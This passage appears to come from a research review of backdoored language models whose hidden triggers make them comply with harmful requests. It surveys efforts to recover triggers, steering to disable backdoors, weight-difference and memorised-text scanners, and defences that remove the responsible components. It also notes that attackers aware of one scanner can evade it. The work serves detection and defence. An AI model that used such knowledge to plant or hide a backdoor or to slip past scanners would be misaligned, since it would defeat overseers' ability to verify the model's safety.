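These models seem to have learned a general tendency to comply that plain requests do not reveal. This differs greatly from the high near-trigger accuracy that Souly and colleagues reported, but training a model to refuse plain requests does not by itself teach it to ignore other strings. The attacked models were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, which suggests that the training had weakened refusal in other ways.

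The planted trigger seems to have an effect beyond that general weakness. Hughes and colleagues used GCG, an automated search for strings that make a model comply, and found generic jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Shen and colleagues also used GCG in their comparison, and training the model to answer safely when prompts contained the strings it found left triggered compliance at 73.87%. If the trigger only exploited the general weakness, this training should have disabled it too. However, the poisoned examples in the retraining data could also have preserved the trigger's effect.

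Hughes and colleagues also changed the search to reward strings that rotate the model's refusal direction. The new search found more effective jailbreaks but still never recovered the planted trigger. They conclude that the trigger seems unrelated to the model's own direction for not refusing. This challenges the idea that a trigger works by suppressing the refusal signal, but a failed search is indirect evidence, because the search might have found easier ways to the same result.

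Their best method searched for tokens that sharply change how much the model relies on the weights that carry out refusal. When combined with a measure of the refusal signal, it recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. A trigger may therefore interfere with the connection between the refusal signal and the answer. That would also help explain why the signal survives harmful fine-tuning, as Zhao and colleagues found.

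A recovery rate of 42% is still too low for a defence to rely on. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested detection methods on a benchmark of attacked models. Some methods could flag a model as attacked, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find because they aren't tied to a single string. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as the year being 2028 by finding changes to a model's activations that produced the hidden behaviour and then interpreting those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

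### Steering without the trigger

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether steering could switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A general direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting sleeper agents worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

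The general direction's failure may count against the idea that hidden misbehaviour is one general state that models enter whenever a trigger appears, but it does not rule it out. A direction can reveal a state without controlling it, and the six questions may have picked up something other than what the triggers change.

Removing a direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but this may not be evidence that the model stored an exact string. Such a direction can contain both the presence of the trigger words and their effect on the model. Removing it might hide the words from later layers, which would stop the attack whether the model had stored an exact string or learned a wider feature. Building the direction from one trigger and testing it on a model attacked with another would be more informative.

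Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to written answers. A similar problem could make a damaged model look safe in tests of refusal, because an incoherent reply to a harmful request is harmless even though it isn't a refusal.

### Traces in the changed weights

Instead of running the suspect model, Khilar looked for the trigger in the difference between its weights and those of the model it came from. For each token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. It then compares the result with several harmless fine-tunes of the same original model:

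token score = (effect in the suspect − mean effect in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

The comparison is necessary because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The raw rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78.

The highest-scoring token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted across two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, "ledger" scored highest of 49,152 candidates. Similar-looking decoys did not count as successes. Fine-tuning therefore left a trace tied to particular words, as we would expect if the model stored at least part of the string.

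The attack does not depend on that trace. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In the 32-layer model Khilar studied, no group of four layers was necessary for the behaviour, though the first eight together were. The model seems to store the reaction in several places, so erasing one visible trace does not remove it.

Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can evade it without weakening the attack. These attacks did not involve refusal, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to refusal, especially in larger models.

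*Watch the Weights* (2025) also starts from the weight difference, but uses it to monitor behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. The method works without knowledge of the trigger. According to Khilar, it flags between 56% and 100% of backdoor prompts with at most 1% false positives, but can detect only behaviours that appear in its calibration data.

Recovering a trigger's exact words from a model shows that the model memorised them, but not that it needs all of them to react. *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a scanner that extracts memorised text from a suspect model and searches it for possible triggers. The scanner relies on the tendency of attacked models to leak their poisoned examples, including the triggers. However, partial or approximate versions of a trigger can also activate the same backdoor.

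The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed output, but in harmful compliance the output depends on the request.

### Parts of the model that triggers share

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), describes three further defences that remove a backdoor by changing or isolating parts of the model. One defence finds the directions in a fine-tuned adapter that carry the trigger's influence and removes them without retraining. This lowered attack success from almost 100% to below 10% while preserving the other skills the adapter had learned. The hidden behaviour must have been at least partly separable from the rest of the fine-tuning.

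Another method encourages that separation during training. It adds several specialised blocks to the model and steers the malicious behaviour into one of them, which the developer can later switch off. In most tests, attack success fell from almost 100% to between 0% and 10%. As with Kim and Lee's merged triggers, the defence itself may have created the separation that made removal possible.

The remaining method is the most informative about unknown triggers because it starts with a finished model and needs no clean copy. Researchers make several copies of the suspect model, train each to react to a different trigger and compare the changes with those in control copies. If different triggers alter the same components, they suppress those components and briefly retrain the model on ordinary tasks to restore the quality of its answers. The method removed backdoors that changed the content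 of answers, caused needless refusals or added dangerous code.

This success suggests that quite different triggers can depend on some of the same components, even if each also leaves traces specific to its wording. But the reported tests do not cover triggered compliance with harmful requests. Researchers testing that case would also need to check whether the treated model still refuses harmful requests without a trigger, because the components that produce compliance after a trigger could overlap with those that produce refusal when the model recognizes harm.
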